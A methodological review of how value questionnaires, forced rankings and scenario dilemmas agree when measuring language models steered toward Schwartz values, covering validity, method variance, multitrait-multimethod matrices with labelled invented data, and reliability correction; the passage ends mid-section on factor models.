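# Do different value questionnaires and scenario tests agree about a steered language model?

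## Value instruments, steering and what agreement between measures means

When language models give advice or compare options, their text favors some values over others. Steering a model means changing its prompt, internal activations or weights so that a chosen value, the steered target, has more influence on what it writes. Researchers test whether the steering worked by giving the model an instrument, which is a fixed set of items with a response format and a scoring rule. Psychologists designed many of these instruments for people.

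Suppose a developer instructs a model to put benevolence first. On the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which asks respondents how similar they are to people in short descriptions, the model's benevolence score rises from 4.5 to 5.5 out of 6. On a set of dilemmas in which helping a friend competes with getting ahead at work, the model makes the same choices as before. The steering effect is the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's score on the same instrument. Here it is positive on the questionnaire and zero on the dilemmas. If the developer had run only one of these tests, their conclusion about whether the steering worked would have depended on which one they chose.

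### Schwartz's circle of values

Benevolence is one of ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Benevolence is the goal of preserving and enhancing the welfare of people one is often in contact with, such as family and friends.

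The ten values form a circle that runs from benevolence to universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control over people and resources) and security (safety and stability). Conformity (holding back impulses that would upset others or break norms) and tradition (respect for inherited customs) share the last wedge, between security and benevolence.

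In Schwartz's circle of values, a single action can usually serve two neighbouring values, while pursuing one value tends to get in the way of those on the opposite side. Someone focused on personal success will often pass up chances to help others, so achievement and power lie opposite benevolence. Schwartz summarises the circle with two axes. One runs from self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) to self-enhancement (power and achievement), and the other from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Samples from 67 nations support this structure.

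Benevolence and conformity can lead to the same helpful act, but Schwartz distinguishes them by motive. Benevolence comes from an internalised concern for others, and conformity from the wish to avoid bad outcomes for oneself. The order of values around these two also varies with the instrument. According to GESIS, a German social science institute that documents survey scales, portrait questionnaires more often place tradition next to benevolence and conformity next to security.

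*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) treats the circle of values as a continuum that researchers can divide as finely as they need. The refined theory divides it into nineteen values and splits benevolence into being a reliable member of one's group and being devoted to its members' welfare.

### Four kinds of instrument

The Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), Schwartz's first instrument, has 57 items that name values directly. A benevolence item might be the word "helpful" with a few words of explanation. Respondents rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their own life, from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). They first pick their most and least important values from a list and use those as anchors when rating the rest. The benevolence score is the mean rating of the benevolence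 items. The SVS mainly measures absolute endorsement, since a respondent can give nearly every value a 6, but the anchoring step adds some ranking.

The PVQ instead describes people, and respondents rate how much each person is like them, in six steps from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One benevolence portrait describes someone who finds it very important to help those nearby and look after their well-being. The word benevolence never appears. Versions of the PVQ have 21, 40 or 57 items, and the longest, the PVQ-RR, covers the nineteen refined values. The score for a value is again a mean and again measures absolute endorsement. On the 21-item version, the benevolence score averages the ratings of only two portraits.

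Researchers often centre ratings from either survey by subtracting the respondent's mean rating across all items from each value score. The centred score measures how important a value is relative to the respondent's other values, rather than how strongly the respondent endorses it. If steering makes a model rate every portrait one point higher, its raw benevolence score rises by one point but its centred score stays the same.

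In best-worst scaling, respondents compare values directly. Lee, Soutar and Louviere, in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, showed respondents small sets of value descriptions and asked which was most important to them and which was least. One set included "helpful, honest, forgiving", "successful, capable, ambitious", and entries for nature, religious humility and social order. A value's score is the number of times it was picked as most important minus the number of times it was picked as least important, divided by the number of times it appeared, so scores range from −1 to +1. If benevolence appears six times and a model picks it as most important four times and as least important once, its score is (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5.

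Each set adds one "most" and one "least", so the counts over all values sum to zero and benevolence can rise only if something else falls. The format measures only relative priority, so a respondent who finds all ten values supremely important can get the same scores as one who finds all ten trivial. Its advantage is that it forces people to distinguish between values. In the study by Lee and colleagues, four values had the same mean rating of 4.36 among the 202 people who took the SVS. A later version for the refined values, used in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, has 21 sets of five items, arranged so that each item appears five times and appears with every other item exactly once.

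Scenario-based measures contain no direct questions about values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 multiple-choice items. The respondent picks one of four options, which two language models wrote to express different Schwartz values. In one item, a separated parent complains that the other parent is taking their three-year-old to a new partner's house, although the two had agreed to talk before any such introduction. The options include insisting on being consulted in future, proposing a meeting to go over the agreement again, and reminding the other parent of the family's traditions.

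The benevolence score is the share of all items on which the respondent picks the benevolence option, minus the 10% expected from random picking. Each value appears in 40% of the items, so the maximum score is 30 points above chance, reached by picking the benevolence option whenever it appears. This score also measures relative priority, because every choice passes over three other values, but it does so in particular situations. It also depends on the test-makers correctly judging which value each action expresses. When Huang and colleagues asked two experts to find the action for a given value in 50 sampled items, the experts succeeded 91.3% of the time on average, which is good evidence that the options are recognisable. It doesn't show whether a respondent picks the helpful option out of benevolence or to keep the peace.

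Some scenarios end in an open question instead of a list of options. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) introduces 1,501 situations in which two values conflict, to measure how a model's free-form advice shifts toward a particular user's values. A person or, more often, another language model then has to judge which values the advice expresses.

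### Three ways to steer a model

The simplest steering method is to add a prompt, which is text that the model processes before it answers and which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Poole and Jahanbakhsh select the two values that matter most for a given user and question, put their names and short definitions into the prompt, and tell the model to align its recommendation with them. The prompt also lists values that bear on the question but that the user considers unimportant, so that the model can play them down. A persona prompt instead tells the model to answer as a person who strongly holds the target value.

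Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers each layer computes from the text so far, while the model generates text. To find a direction for benevolence, a researcher collects pairs of responses, one that strongly expresses benevolence and one that does not, runs the model on both, and takes the difference in activations. During generation, the researcher adds this steering vector v to the activation h at selected layers, giving h + αv, where α is the strength. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used at most two vectors at a time, because adding more diluted each direction and made incoherent text more likely. *Steering Geometry* (2026) warns that researchers who evaluate only one isolated behaviour cannot tell whether the vector encodes something of the value's meaning or exploits a shortcut specific to that behaviour.

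Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. For each value, they train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay frozen. Each training pair contains two pieces of advice, one that expresses the value and one that doesn't. This training is much closer to a dilemma than to a rating scale, so the fine-tuned model could plausibly shift more on dilemmas. A prompt that names and defines benevolence resembles a PVQ portrait more than a dilemma.

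### Agreement, reliability and prediction

In psychology, a construct is what an instrument is supposed to measure. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a systematic pattern in a language model's responses and makes no claim about an inner psychological state. In that sense, a model can have a benevolence score whether or not it experiences benevolence.

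Convergent validity is the degree to which different instruments for the same construct agree. If prompting for benevolence raises the benevolence score on the PVQ, on best-worst scaling and in scenarios, the three converge. Discriminant validity is the degree to which measures of different constructs give different results. If steering the model toward power raised a benevolence score as much as steering it toward benevolence did, the scale would be no use for measuring benevolence, however well it agreed with other instruments.

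Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle should correlate, so how distinct two values should be depends on how far apart they are on the circle. In the German sample that GESIS analysed with the 21-item questionnaire, the estimated correlation was .83 between benevolence and universalism and .09 between benevolence and power, which is roughly the pattern the theory predicts. However, power and achievement correlated at .98, so for practical purposes the questionnaire did not separate them in that sample. A claim to have steered a model toward one and away from the other would need better evidence than these items could provide.

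Two measures can also agree because of method variance, which is variation in scores caused by the response format or item style rather than the construct. For example, some people use the upper end of any rating scale, which makes all their values look important. In the study by Lee and colleagues, raw SVS scores for almost all the values correlated positively with one another, including those for opposing values. When the researchers compared those scores with how often people reported twenty everyday behaviours, they found 86 significant correlations between a value and a behaviour that belonged to a different value. Only 20 remained after they controlled for each person's average rating. Two rating questionnaires given to the same model could agree for the same reason. To separate the effects of method and construct, researchers measure several constructs with several methods and compare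 the results in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Schwartz developed the PVQ partly to check that the circle of values in his theory was not a product of the SVS.

Reliability is the degree to which an instrument gives the same result when repeated. Researchers usually check this in models by rewording the prompt or shuffling the items. Huang and colleagues used five wordings of each test and found that PVQ scores varied by 9.3% of their mean, compared with 2.5% for scenario choices. Low variation is not evidence of convergence, because an instrument can give steady results and still measure the wrong thing. High variation, however, limits how far two instruments can agree. The observed correlation between two measures is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Schwartz reports average reliabilities in human samples of .61 for the SVS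 and .64 for the 40-item PVQ (these figures reflect how well the items for one value correlate with one another). Two scales with these reliabilities would correlate at only about .62 (the square root of .61 × .64) even if they measured exactly the same thing.

Agreement between tests also does not show that they predict behaviour outside a test. Schwartz had 90 people fill in the SVS and then decide how to divide money between themselves and an unidentified member of their group. Benevolence correlated at .38 with the cooperative choice and power at −.37. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated, compared with between 35% and 43% in the other groups. Valuing benevolence was not enough by itself, which fits Schwartz's view that the trade-off between competing values guides action.

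Comparable evidence is harder to get for a language model. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) compares the PVQ with choices among charitable causes, a dilemma about cooperation and an 85-item questionnaire on everyday behaviour. The behaviour questionnaire is itself a self-report, and a model that picks a charity in reply to a prompt is arguably still answering a test item.

### Two readings of a disagreement

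The developer's conflicting results may reflect a fault in either instrument. The model was prompted to put benevolence first and then rated portraits of helpful people on the PVQ, so a high rating may show only that it matched the portraits to the prompt. The dilemmas may instead be at fault, because if the unsteered model already chose the benevolent option nearly every time, its score had little room to rise.

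The other interpretation is that both instruments work but measure different things. The questionnaire records how the model describes itself, and the dilemmas record what it recommends when values compete. In that case, steering changed the model's self-description but not its recommendations. Absolute and relative scores can also diverge. If the prompt raised the model's ratings of achievement and power along with benevolence, its raw PVQ score could rise while its choices stayed the same, and both results would be correct.

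Schwartz's theory leaves some room for this in people. His surveys deliberately avoid naming a context, and he accepts that a person's priorities in a given situation may vary around their general ones. For models, Ye and colleagues report that values derived from questionnaires frequently diverge from those in open-ended answers, which they see as a challenge to the assumption that values are stable across situations. The developer could use a third instrument to settle the disagreement, but the choice of instrument matters here too. If best-worst scaling agreed with the PVQ, that might be because the model's priorities really had changed, or because the model reports directly what is important to it in both formats.

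## How far value surveys and forced rankings agree in people and in models

Psychologists have compared value surveys in people for decades, and their results give a rough standard for how much agreement to expect from a model. Much of this evidence is about groups, though. Two surveys may rank a group's values in the same order on average, or produce the same circular pattern of correlations between values, and still give the same person quite different scores. A developer who has steered a model has only one respondent, so the most important question is whether two instruments give that respondent similar scores.

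### Two rating surveys

Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001), in *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values*, presented the PVQ as a less abstract way to measure the ten values and used it to test the theory in cultures that had been beyond its range. They surveyed representative samples of 3,210 people in South Africa and 5,867 in Italy, as well as 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14. In all three samples, the values formed roughly the circle that the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the circle doesn't depend on the SVS's method of naming values outright. It doesn't show whether a particular South African would have scored similarly for benevolence on the SVS.

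The researchers measured the values of 200 Israeli students with both surveys and found convergent and discriminant validity. They used only one sample, made up entirely of students. Because both surveys use ratings, method variance could also make them look more alike than they are, while random error makes them look less alike. Schwartz's average reliabilities limit the correlation for the same value to about .62, so a correlation of .5 would be a strong result.

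How distinct the values appear also depends on the analysis. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz report in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* that many studies had confirmed the theory with smallest space analysis, which maps the values as points, with strongly correlated ones close together. Researchers then tested the short PVQ from the European Social Survey with confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether the answers fit ten separate underlying factors, and found low discriminant validity. Both results can be right, because a map can correctly place achievement next to power even when the two correlate as strongly as they did in the German sample.

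### Choosing instead of rating

The best-worst survey by Lee and colleagues allows a harder test, because it does not use the SVS's rating scale. They took three SVS items for each of the ten values, preferring items that had reliably appeared in the right part of Schwartz's circle in 185 earlier studies. They arranged the values in 11 sets of up to six. In the main version, each respondent saw every value six times and every pair of values three times.

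The researchers randomly gave the SVS to 202 members of an online consumer panel in Western Australia and the best-worst survey to 404 others. The table shows the average scores.

| Value | SVS rating (−1 to 7) | Best-worst score (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.51 | .40 |
| Universalism | 4.36 | .13 |
| Security | 4.36 | .06 |
| Self-direction | 4.36 | .18 |
| Conformity | 4.36 | .13 |
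| Achievement | 4.14 | −.03 |
| Hedonism | 3.58 | −.02 |
| Stimulation | 3.29 | −.09 |
| Tradition | 2.97 | −.22 |
| Power | 1.89 | −.55 |

Across the ten values, the two columns correlate at .94. Power accounts for some of this, since both groups put it far below everything else, but the correlation is still .85 without it. Both groups put benevolence first and stimulation, tradition and power last. Agreement is weaker in the middle of the list, where security and self-direction tie on the SVS but self-direction ranks higher when people have to choose.

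The surveys also differ on how far ahead benevolence is. On the SVS, it leads the next values by 0.15 points, about an eighth of the standard deviation between respondents. On the best-worst survey, it leads self-direction by 0.22, about six tenths of a standard deviation. People apparently rate several values almost as highly as benevolence but pick benevolence when they can have only one. If a steered model did the same, steering would have a large effect on its choices but very little on its ratings.

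Each person took only one of the surveys, so these figures can't show whether an individual would have got matching scores on all of them. Averaging over hundreds of people removes most individual differences and random error, which usually makes surveys seem to agree more than they do for any one respondent.

Lee and colleagues also mapped the correlations between values in each group. The order of the values around the best-worst map correlated at .99 with the order Schwartz's theory predicts, compared with .73 for the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS). On the SVS map, achievement and security were near benevolence, but the theory places them on either side of power.

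Part of this advantage probably comes from using raw SVS ratings for the map, as Schwartz recommends. In the comparison with everyday behaviours, best-worst scaling did better than raw ratings but no better than ratings adjusted for each person's average. Raw ratings produced 55 significant correlations between a value and the behaviour linked to a non-neighbouring value, compared with 7 for adjusted ratings and 8 for best-worst scores.

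Other results are somewhat more favourable to best-worst scaling. In *An Examination of the Relationship between Values and Holiday Benefits across Cultures*, Lee, Soutar and colleagues compared best-worst scaling with ratings in four countries and found more significant correlations between values and travel benefits with best-worst scaling.

The evidence for the refined theory of nineteen values used to depend on a single instrument, the PVQ-RR. *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* (Lee, Sneddon and colleagues, 2019) tested the theory with a best-worst survey in three studies of 784, 439 and 383 people. The respondents were adults from Australia and the United States, according to *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*. In the last study, the researchers compared the best-worst survey with the PVQ-RR and with behaviours that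 express particular values, and found convergent and discriminant validity for the nineteen values. They also confirmed that people gave similar answers when they retook the best-worst survey.

This is stronger evidence than the agreement between the SVS and the PVQ, because a habit of rating everything highly can't raise a best-worst score. It also suggests that a large disagreement between the two formats in a model would be unusual by human standards.

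In the refined survey, respondents pick the most and least important item in each set of five. This settles seven of the ten pairwise comparisons but leaves the order of the middle three items open. No pair appears in more than one set, so the researcher has to estimate the missing comparisons from how often a respondent chose each item overall. *The effect of similarity between owner's values and their perceptions*, a study of pet owners, gives the rationale that each item has an underlying value for the respondent, which is measured by how often they choose it.

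Each item appears five times, so a single respondent's scores move in steps of 0.2. If a model changes one answer and picks a benevolence item as most important instead of an achievement item, the benevolence item's score rises by 0.2 and the achievement item's score falls by 0.2. A steering effect of that size is therefore hard to tell from noise in one run of the survey.

### The dispute over rating and ranking

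Supporters of rating scales argue that the scales are easier for people to answer, allow longer lists of values and have better statistical properties. A rating can also record that someone opposes a value, whereas a ranking only shows that the person put it last.

The main argument for ranking is that most people approve of most values. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* uses best-worst scaling because respondents tend to rate most values between "somewhat important" and "very important", which leaves little variation to analyse. Forced choices spread the scores out. For example, a respondent who gives every value the top rating can still pick benevolence more often than the others.

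Supporters of ratings can reply that centring solves most of this problem, and the behaviour results support them. Lee and colleagues object that centring may remove true differences along with the response bias, since some people may care more about values in general. They argue that best-worst scaling does as well as centred ratings "without any loss of information". That seems too generous, because a best-worst survey doesn't measure the overall strength of someone's values in the first place.

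Ranking also makes the scores depend on one another. If steering raises a model's benevolence score by 0.9 on a best-worst survey of ten equally frequent values, the other nine scores must fall by 0.1 on average, whether or not the steering had any separate effect on them. If k scores have equal variance and always sum to zero, their average correlation is −1/(k − 1), or about −.11 for ten values. Some negative correlations between values on a forced-choice survey therefore result from the scoring method.

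This may help explain earlier findings in people. Lee and colleagues cite many studies in which ratings and rankings gave a similar average order of values, and several in which the correlations between values differed. A change of format can alter these correlations without changing the average order.

Centred ratings have much the same dependence, because subtracting a respondent's mean also forces some scores down when others rise. Raw ratings avoid it but are the most affected by response habits. Schwartz's theory also offers a reason to accept the dependence. It holds that people act on trade-offs between values, so researchers may need to know the relative priority of those values. For a steered model, it makes sense to collect both raw ratings and forced choices.

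### Survey ratings from language models

In *Do AI Models Have Values?* (2026), Zhang and Han gave the full 57-item SVS to 30 models from ten developers. The models answered with a number on the survey's nine-point scale, and repeated trials produced more than 50,000 observations. Six of the models took the survey in both Chinese and English. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues summarise the study in *GYROval* (2026), in a review of value tests for language models.

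Zhang and Han also report a correlation of .67 between contrasts in SVS scores and a persona vector, which is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character or trait. The two measures therefore share about 45% of their variance, which is some evidence that differences in the ratings reflect more than a habit of choosing certain numbers.

The precision of this estimate depends on the number of independent contrasts behind it. The 95% confidence interval would run from about .07 to .91 with ten contrasts, and from .50 to .79 with 57. Comparing activations with ratings also doesn't test whether two questionnaires agree. A direction inside the model could correlate closely with the model's SVS ratings even if the model's forced choices ranked the values differently.

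Researchers also use the SVS to check whether a persona prompt has worked. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) gave models cultural personas for an experiment on blame, then ran the SVS under the same prompts. It scored the 57 items on seven cultural orientations instead of the ten personal values. Among the orientations, hierarchy covers authority, wealth and social power, and mastery includes success, ambition and influence.

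Studies that use the same items can therefore report scores that don't correspond value by value. This kind of check also tests only the ratings, and a model may change its ratings just by matching the items to the prompt.

According to Didenko and colleagues, Rozen and colleagues (2025) gave the PVQ-RR to six models and compared the correlations between the nineteen values with those from 53,472 people. The models reproduced the human circle of values only under a specific prompting strategy. The circle is part of the evidence that a survey works in people, but in models it may depend on how the researcher words the prompt.

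### Forced choices and the position of the answer

Models also have response habits that affect forced choices. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the same answer slot up to 91.67% of the time. Telling the model that the options were in random order didn't help. Brucks and Toubia removed the bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt. Newer models may be less biased than GPT-4, but researchers would have to check each one.

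Three studies that Didenko and colleagues review don't settle whether forced choice makes models' values look stronger or weaker, because they used different questions and models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that survey answers moved toward random choice after they corrected for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural effects when they let models answer freely, while Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers across multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

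The same problem would affect a best-worst survey of a model. A researcher could balance the positions by presenting each of the 21 sets five times, rotating the items so that each appears once in every position. One pass through the survey would then take 105 prompts.

Rotation would keep the position bias from favouring particular values, but it would not restore the information lost to that bias. Suppose a model makes 40% of its "most" and "least" choices by position alone and the rest by value. After rotation, the position choices cancel out on average, and every score shrinks to 60% of what it would otherwise be. The order of the values stays the same, but a true steering effect of 0.5 appears as 0.3. If steering also changed how often the model chose by position, the scores could move without any change in the model's priorities.

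### Sorting 140 statements

Researchers have also tried other ways to make models rank values. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* looks at how models trade values off against each other, starting from 3,302 value labels that a language model condensed to 2,940. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a Q-sort, in which respondents sort statements into columns that each hold a fixed number.

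Zheng and colleagues wrote 140 moral statements and assigned each one to a value in Schwartz's refined theory. Respondents sort the statements into nine columns, from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest priority). Each end column holds 8 statements and the middle one holds 28, so adding a statement to a full top column means taking another out. The sort therefore records relative priority, like best-worst scaling, but across all the statements at once.

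The researchers had 35 people living in 22 countries sort the statements on a screen. They asked 12 models to list all the statement numbers from highest to lowest priority, and a script divided each list into the nine columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperature settings, which control how random its output is, for a total of 240 sorts.

Some models were much more consistent than others. Two models from the Qwen family gave the same sort every time, and the average correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs was at least .98. For GPT-5.1 it was only about .47. But a model that received the same list each time could be perfectly consistent without ranking the statements by value, just by returning the numbers in their original order.

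To compare models with people, Zheng and colleagues grouped the human sorts into three shared viewpoints, called Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability. They used these viewpoints to map how the statements relate to one another, made a similar map for each model, and rotated one map to fit the other as closely as possible. The best match was a correlation of .37. When they compared the distances between statements instead, the best match was .18.

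These low figures are hard to interpret because the human map reflects differences between people's viewpoints, while a model's map reflects differences between repeated runs of the same model, which may be mostly noise. The two perfectly consistent Qwen models had no variation to analyse, so they received no score.

A simpler comparison correlates a model's average sort with whichever of the three human viewpoints it matches best. The median correlation was .14 and the highest was .33. Models that did better on this comparison tended to do worse on the rotated maps (correlation −.41). Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps contain information that average priorities don't. The maps may instead mostly reflect noise. The average sort seems the better score for judging a steered model, because it at least shows which statements moved up or down.

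The study doesn't compare the Q-sort with a rating survey of the same models, so it can't show whether the two formats agree. It does show that Q-sort results can change a lot when the instructions are reworded. For GPT-5.1, the average sorts under different wordings correlated at only .10 at the lower temperature and .30 at the higher one.

Random variation between runs can't easily explain such low figures. Each average came from three runs, and GPT-5.1's rankings correlated at about .48 between single runs with the same wording. If the wording made no difference, two such averages should correlate at about .74 (3r/(1 + 2r), where r is the correlation between single runs). This was a small check on one model, but the gap is large. Steering by prompt also changes the wording, so a developer who used a Q-sort to test steering would need control prompts that reword the instructions without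 naming a value.

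## Designing a multitrait-multimethod test for a steered model

If steering raises a model's benevolence score on both the PVQ and a best-worst survey, the model's priorities may have changed, or the steering may have changed how it answers surveys in general. A single correlation between the two surveys can't separate these explanations. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix to separate explanations like these.

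Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because both affect the scores. They define reliability as agreement between measures of the same trait when the methods are as similar as possible, and validity as that agreement when the methods are as different as possible. By that standard, agreement between the PVQ and a set of dilemmas is better evidence of validity than agreement between two surveys.

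### The matrix and its four criteria

Suppose a developer steers one model toward benevolence, power, tradition or self-direction, by prompt or by activation vector, at five strengths, which gives 40 conditions. In each condition, the model takes the PVQ, a best-worst survey (BWS) and a set of dilemmas, and the developer scores each test for benevolence (B), power (P) and tradition (T). The nine scores have 36 pairwise correlations across the conditions. The table shows invented results, with reliabilities in brackets and correlations between two measures of the same value in bold.

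| | PVQ B | PVQ P | PVQ T | BWS B | BWS P | BWS T | Dilemmas B | Dilemmas P | Dilemmas T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ B | (.85) | | | | | | | | |
| PVQ P | −.15 | (.87) | | | | | | | |
| PVQ T | .27 | .09 | (.84) | | | | | | |
| BWS B | **.65** | −.32 | .13 | (.86) | | | | | |
| BWS P | −.31 | **.67** | −.06 | −.40 | (.88) | | | | |
| BWS T | .12 | −.05 | **.62** | .09 | −.12 | (.85) | | | |
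| Dilemmas B | **.57** | −.29 | .11 | **.62** | −.31 | .12 | (.75) | | |
| Dilemmas P | −.28 | **.59** | −.06 | −.32 | **.64** | −.05 | −.31 | (.78) | |
| Dilemmas T | .10 | −.07 | **.55** | .13 | −.06 | **.60** | .11 | −.08 | (.74) |

Campbell and Fiske's first criterion, convergent validity, is that different measures of the same value should correlate significantly above zero and strongly enough to justify further study. With 40 independent conditions, a correlation must exceed about .31 to be significant at the 5% level. The bold correlations range from .55 to .67, so they all pass.

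The other three criteria concern discriminant validity. The first is that each bold correlation should be higher than the correlations in its row and column that pair different values on different instruments. PVQ benevolence correlates at .65 with best-worst benevolence but at only .12 with best-worst tradition. Campbell and Fiske thought this requirement almost too obvious to mention, but found that published tests often failed it.

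Each bold correlation should also be higher than the correlations between different values on the same instrument. This is harder to meet because two scores from one instrument share a format. In one study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reviewed, peer ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In the invented matrix, the highest correlation between different values on one instrument is .27, well below all the bold figures.

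Finally, the values should relate to one another in the same way whichever instruments the developer uses. Here, benevolence and power always have the lowest correlation and benevolence and tradition the highest, which fits Schwartz's circle. Because the theory predicts some negative correlations, the developer should compare their size as well as their sign. The strongest is −.40, which is still weaker than every correlation between two measures of the same value.

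### Agreement that comes from the format

Now suppose that strong steering impairs the model, so that it falls back on answering habits. The more strongly the developer steers it, the higher it rates every portrait on the PVQ, and the more often it picks an item near the top of a best-worst set as most important. The developer has not rotated the items, and benevolence, power and tradition happen to be near the top of most sets. The results, again invented, might look like this:

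| | PVQ B | PVQ P | PVQ T | BWS B | BWS P | BWS T | Dilemmas B | Dilemmas P | Dilemmas T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ B | (.85) | | | | | | | | |
| PVQ P | .53 | (.87) | | | | | | | |
| PVQ T | .63 | .59 | (.84) | | | | | | |
| BWS B | **.55** | .33 | .43 | (.86) | | | | | |
| BWS P | .32 | **.56** | .38 | .47 | (.88) | | | | |
| BWS T | .44 | .39 | **.54** | .58 | .53 | (.85) | | | |
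| Dilemmas B | **.21** | −.11 | .04 | **.22** | −.10 | .05 | (.75) | | |
| Dilemmas P | −.10 | **.23** | −.02 | −.11 | **.21** | −.01 | −.10 | (.78) | |
| Dilemmas T | .03 | −.02 | **.20** | .04 | −.03 | **.19** | .11 | .02 | (.74) |

The correlation of .55 between the two benevolence surveys is not enough to show that they agree, because PVQ benevolence correlates even more strongly with PVQ tradition (.63) and almost as strongly with PVQ power (.53), which should be its opposite. None of the survey scores correlates significantly with the dilemma score for the same value.

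Two of the criteria would miss part of this problem. The surveys' benevolence scores correlate at .55, which is still higher than the correlations of .32 to .44 between different values across those surveys. The correlations between values also keep the same order on each instrument, with benevolence and power correlating least. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an index of this similarity, which correlates the relations between traits on one instrument with those on another. For the PVQ and the dilemmas, the index would be almost exactly 1.

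Marsh and colleagues also compare the average correlation between different traits on each instrument, and this comparison does reveal the problem. The average is .58 on the PVQ and .53 on the best-worst survey, but .01 on the dilemmas. In the first matrix, all three averages were between −.14 and .07.

When two methods share a response habit, all the correlations between them rise, including those for the same trait. Campbell and Fiske therefore look at how far the same-trait correlations exceed the others. In the second matrix, same-value correlations between the two surveys average .55, and different-value correlations average .38. The surveys share some information about specific values, but much less than one would infer from the .55 alone. In the first matrix, the corresponding averages are .65 and −.08.

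If two methods don't converge, Campbell and Fiske consider three explanations: neither method is adequate, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. In the second matrix, the surveys are more likely to be at fault because they show high correlations between opposing values. The dilemmas could still be poor measures of benevolence, and the developer would need another behavioural test to find out.

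### How much format matters in language models

Scoring format has a large effect on how language models compare. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, then tested whether two benchmarks ranked the models more similarly if they shared a concept or a scoring format. Both predicted more similar rankings, but a shared format was the stronger predictor (a coefficient of .275, against .138 for a shared concept).

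When Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks only by whether a language model scored them, the coefficient for format rose to .526 and a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. These benchmarks did not measure Schwartz values, and the researchers could not test every concept in every format, which a steering study can do. Even so, two tests of free-form advice could agree about a steered model because a language model judges both.

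In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured response habits more directly. They gave 56 models a personality inventory with items worded in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. A neurotic respondent should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while one who favours high numbers will agree with both.

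Average answers to the two kinds of item correlated at between −.69 and −.82 among 20,993 people, depending on the trait, and at between +.61 and +.81 among the models. Meyer and colleagues estimate that response bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation between respondents, where r is this correlation. That is 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people.

The study tested unsteered models, and steering might create larger real differences that make the bias less important. It also covered personality and risk-taking rather than values. But the PVQ is poorly suited to ruling out this bias, because its portraits describe people who hold each value and have no reversed versions. A developer would have to write reversed portraits or use a different format.

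### Correcting for unreliability

Random error lowers the observed correlation between two instruments. A formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904, which *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* sets out, estimates what the correlation would be without that error:

corrected r = r / √(rel₁ × rel₂)

Here, r is the observed correlation, and rel₁ and rel₂ are the reliabilities of the two instruments. If the PVQ and the dilemmas correlate at .55 and have reliabilities of .90 and .70, the corrected correlation is .55/√(.90 × .70), or about .69. The correction raises their estimated shared variance from about 30% to about 48%.

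The correction does not remove method variance. In the second matrix, it would raise the correlation between the two benevolence surveys from .55 to .64, although most of that agreement comes from answering habits. A consistent answering habit raises reliability coefficients just as a consistent trait does. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, Meyer and colleagues found that models' answers looked highly reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of .85 to .96, when all or nearly all the items were scored in the same direction. On instruments with balanced items, the average correlation between items was about zero.

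Correcting a correlation for unreliability does not make an uncertain result more certain. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a correlation of .40 between models' self-reported verbosity and people's ratings of it. Correcting for unreliability raised it to .71. But the 95% confidence interval for the original correlation ran from −.18 to .70, and applying the same correction to both ends gives a range from about −.32 to more than 1. It makes sense to report the observed correlation, its interval and both reliabilities alongside any corrected figure.

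### Factor models of value and format

Researchers can also estimate the effects of trait and method with a factor model, which treats each score as a weighted sum of unobserved factors. For PVQ benevolence, the model would be:

score = a × benevolence + b × PVQ format + error

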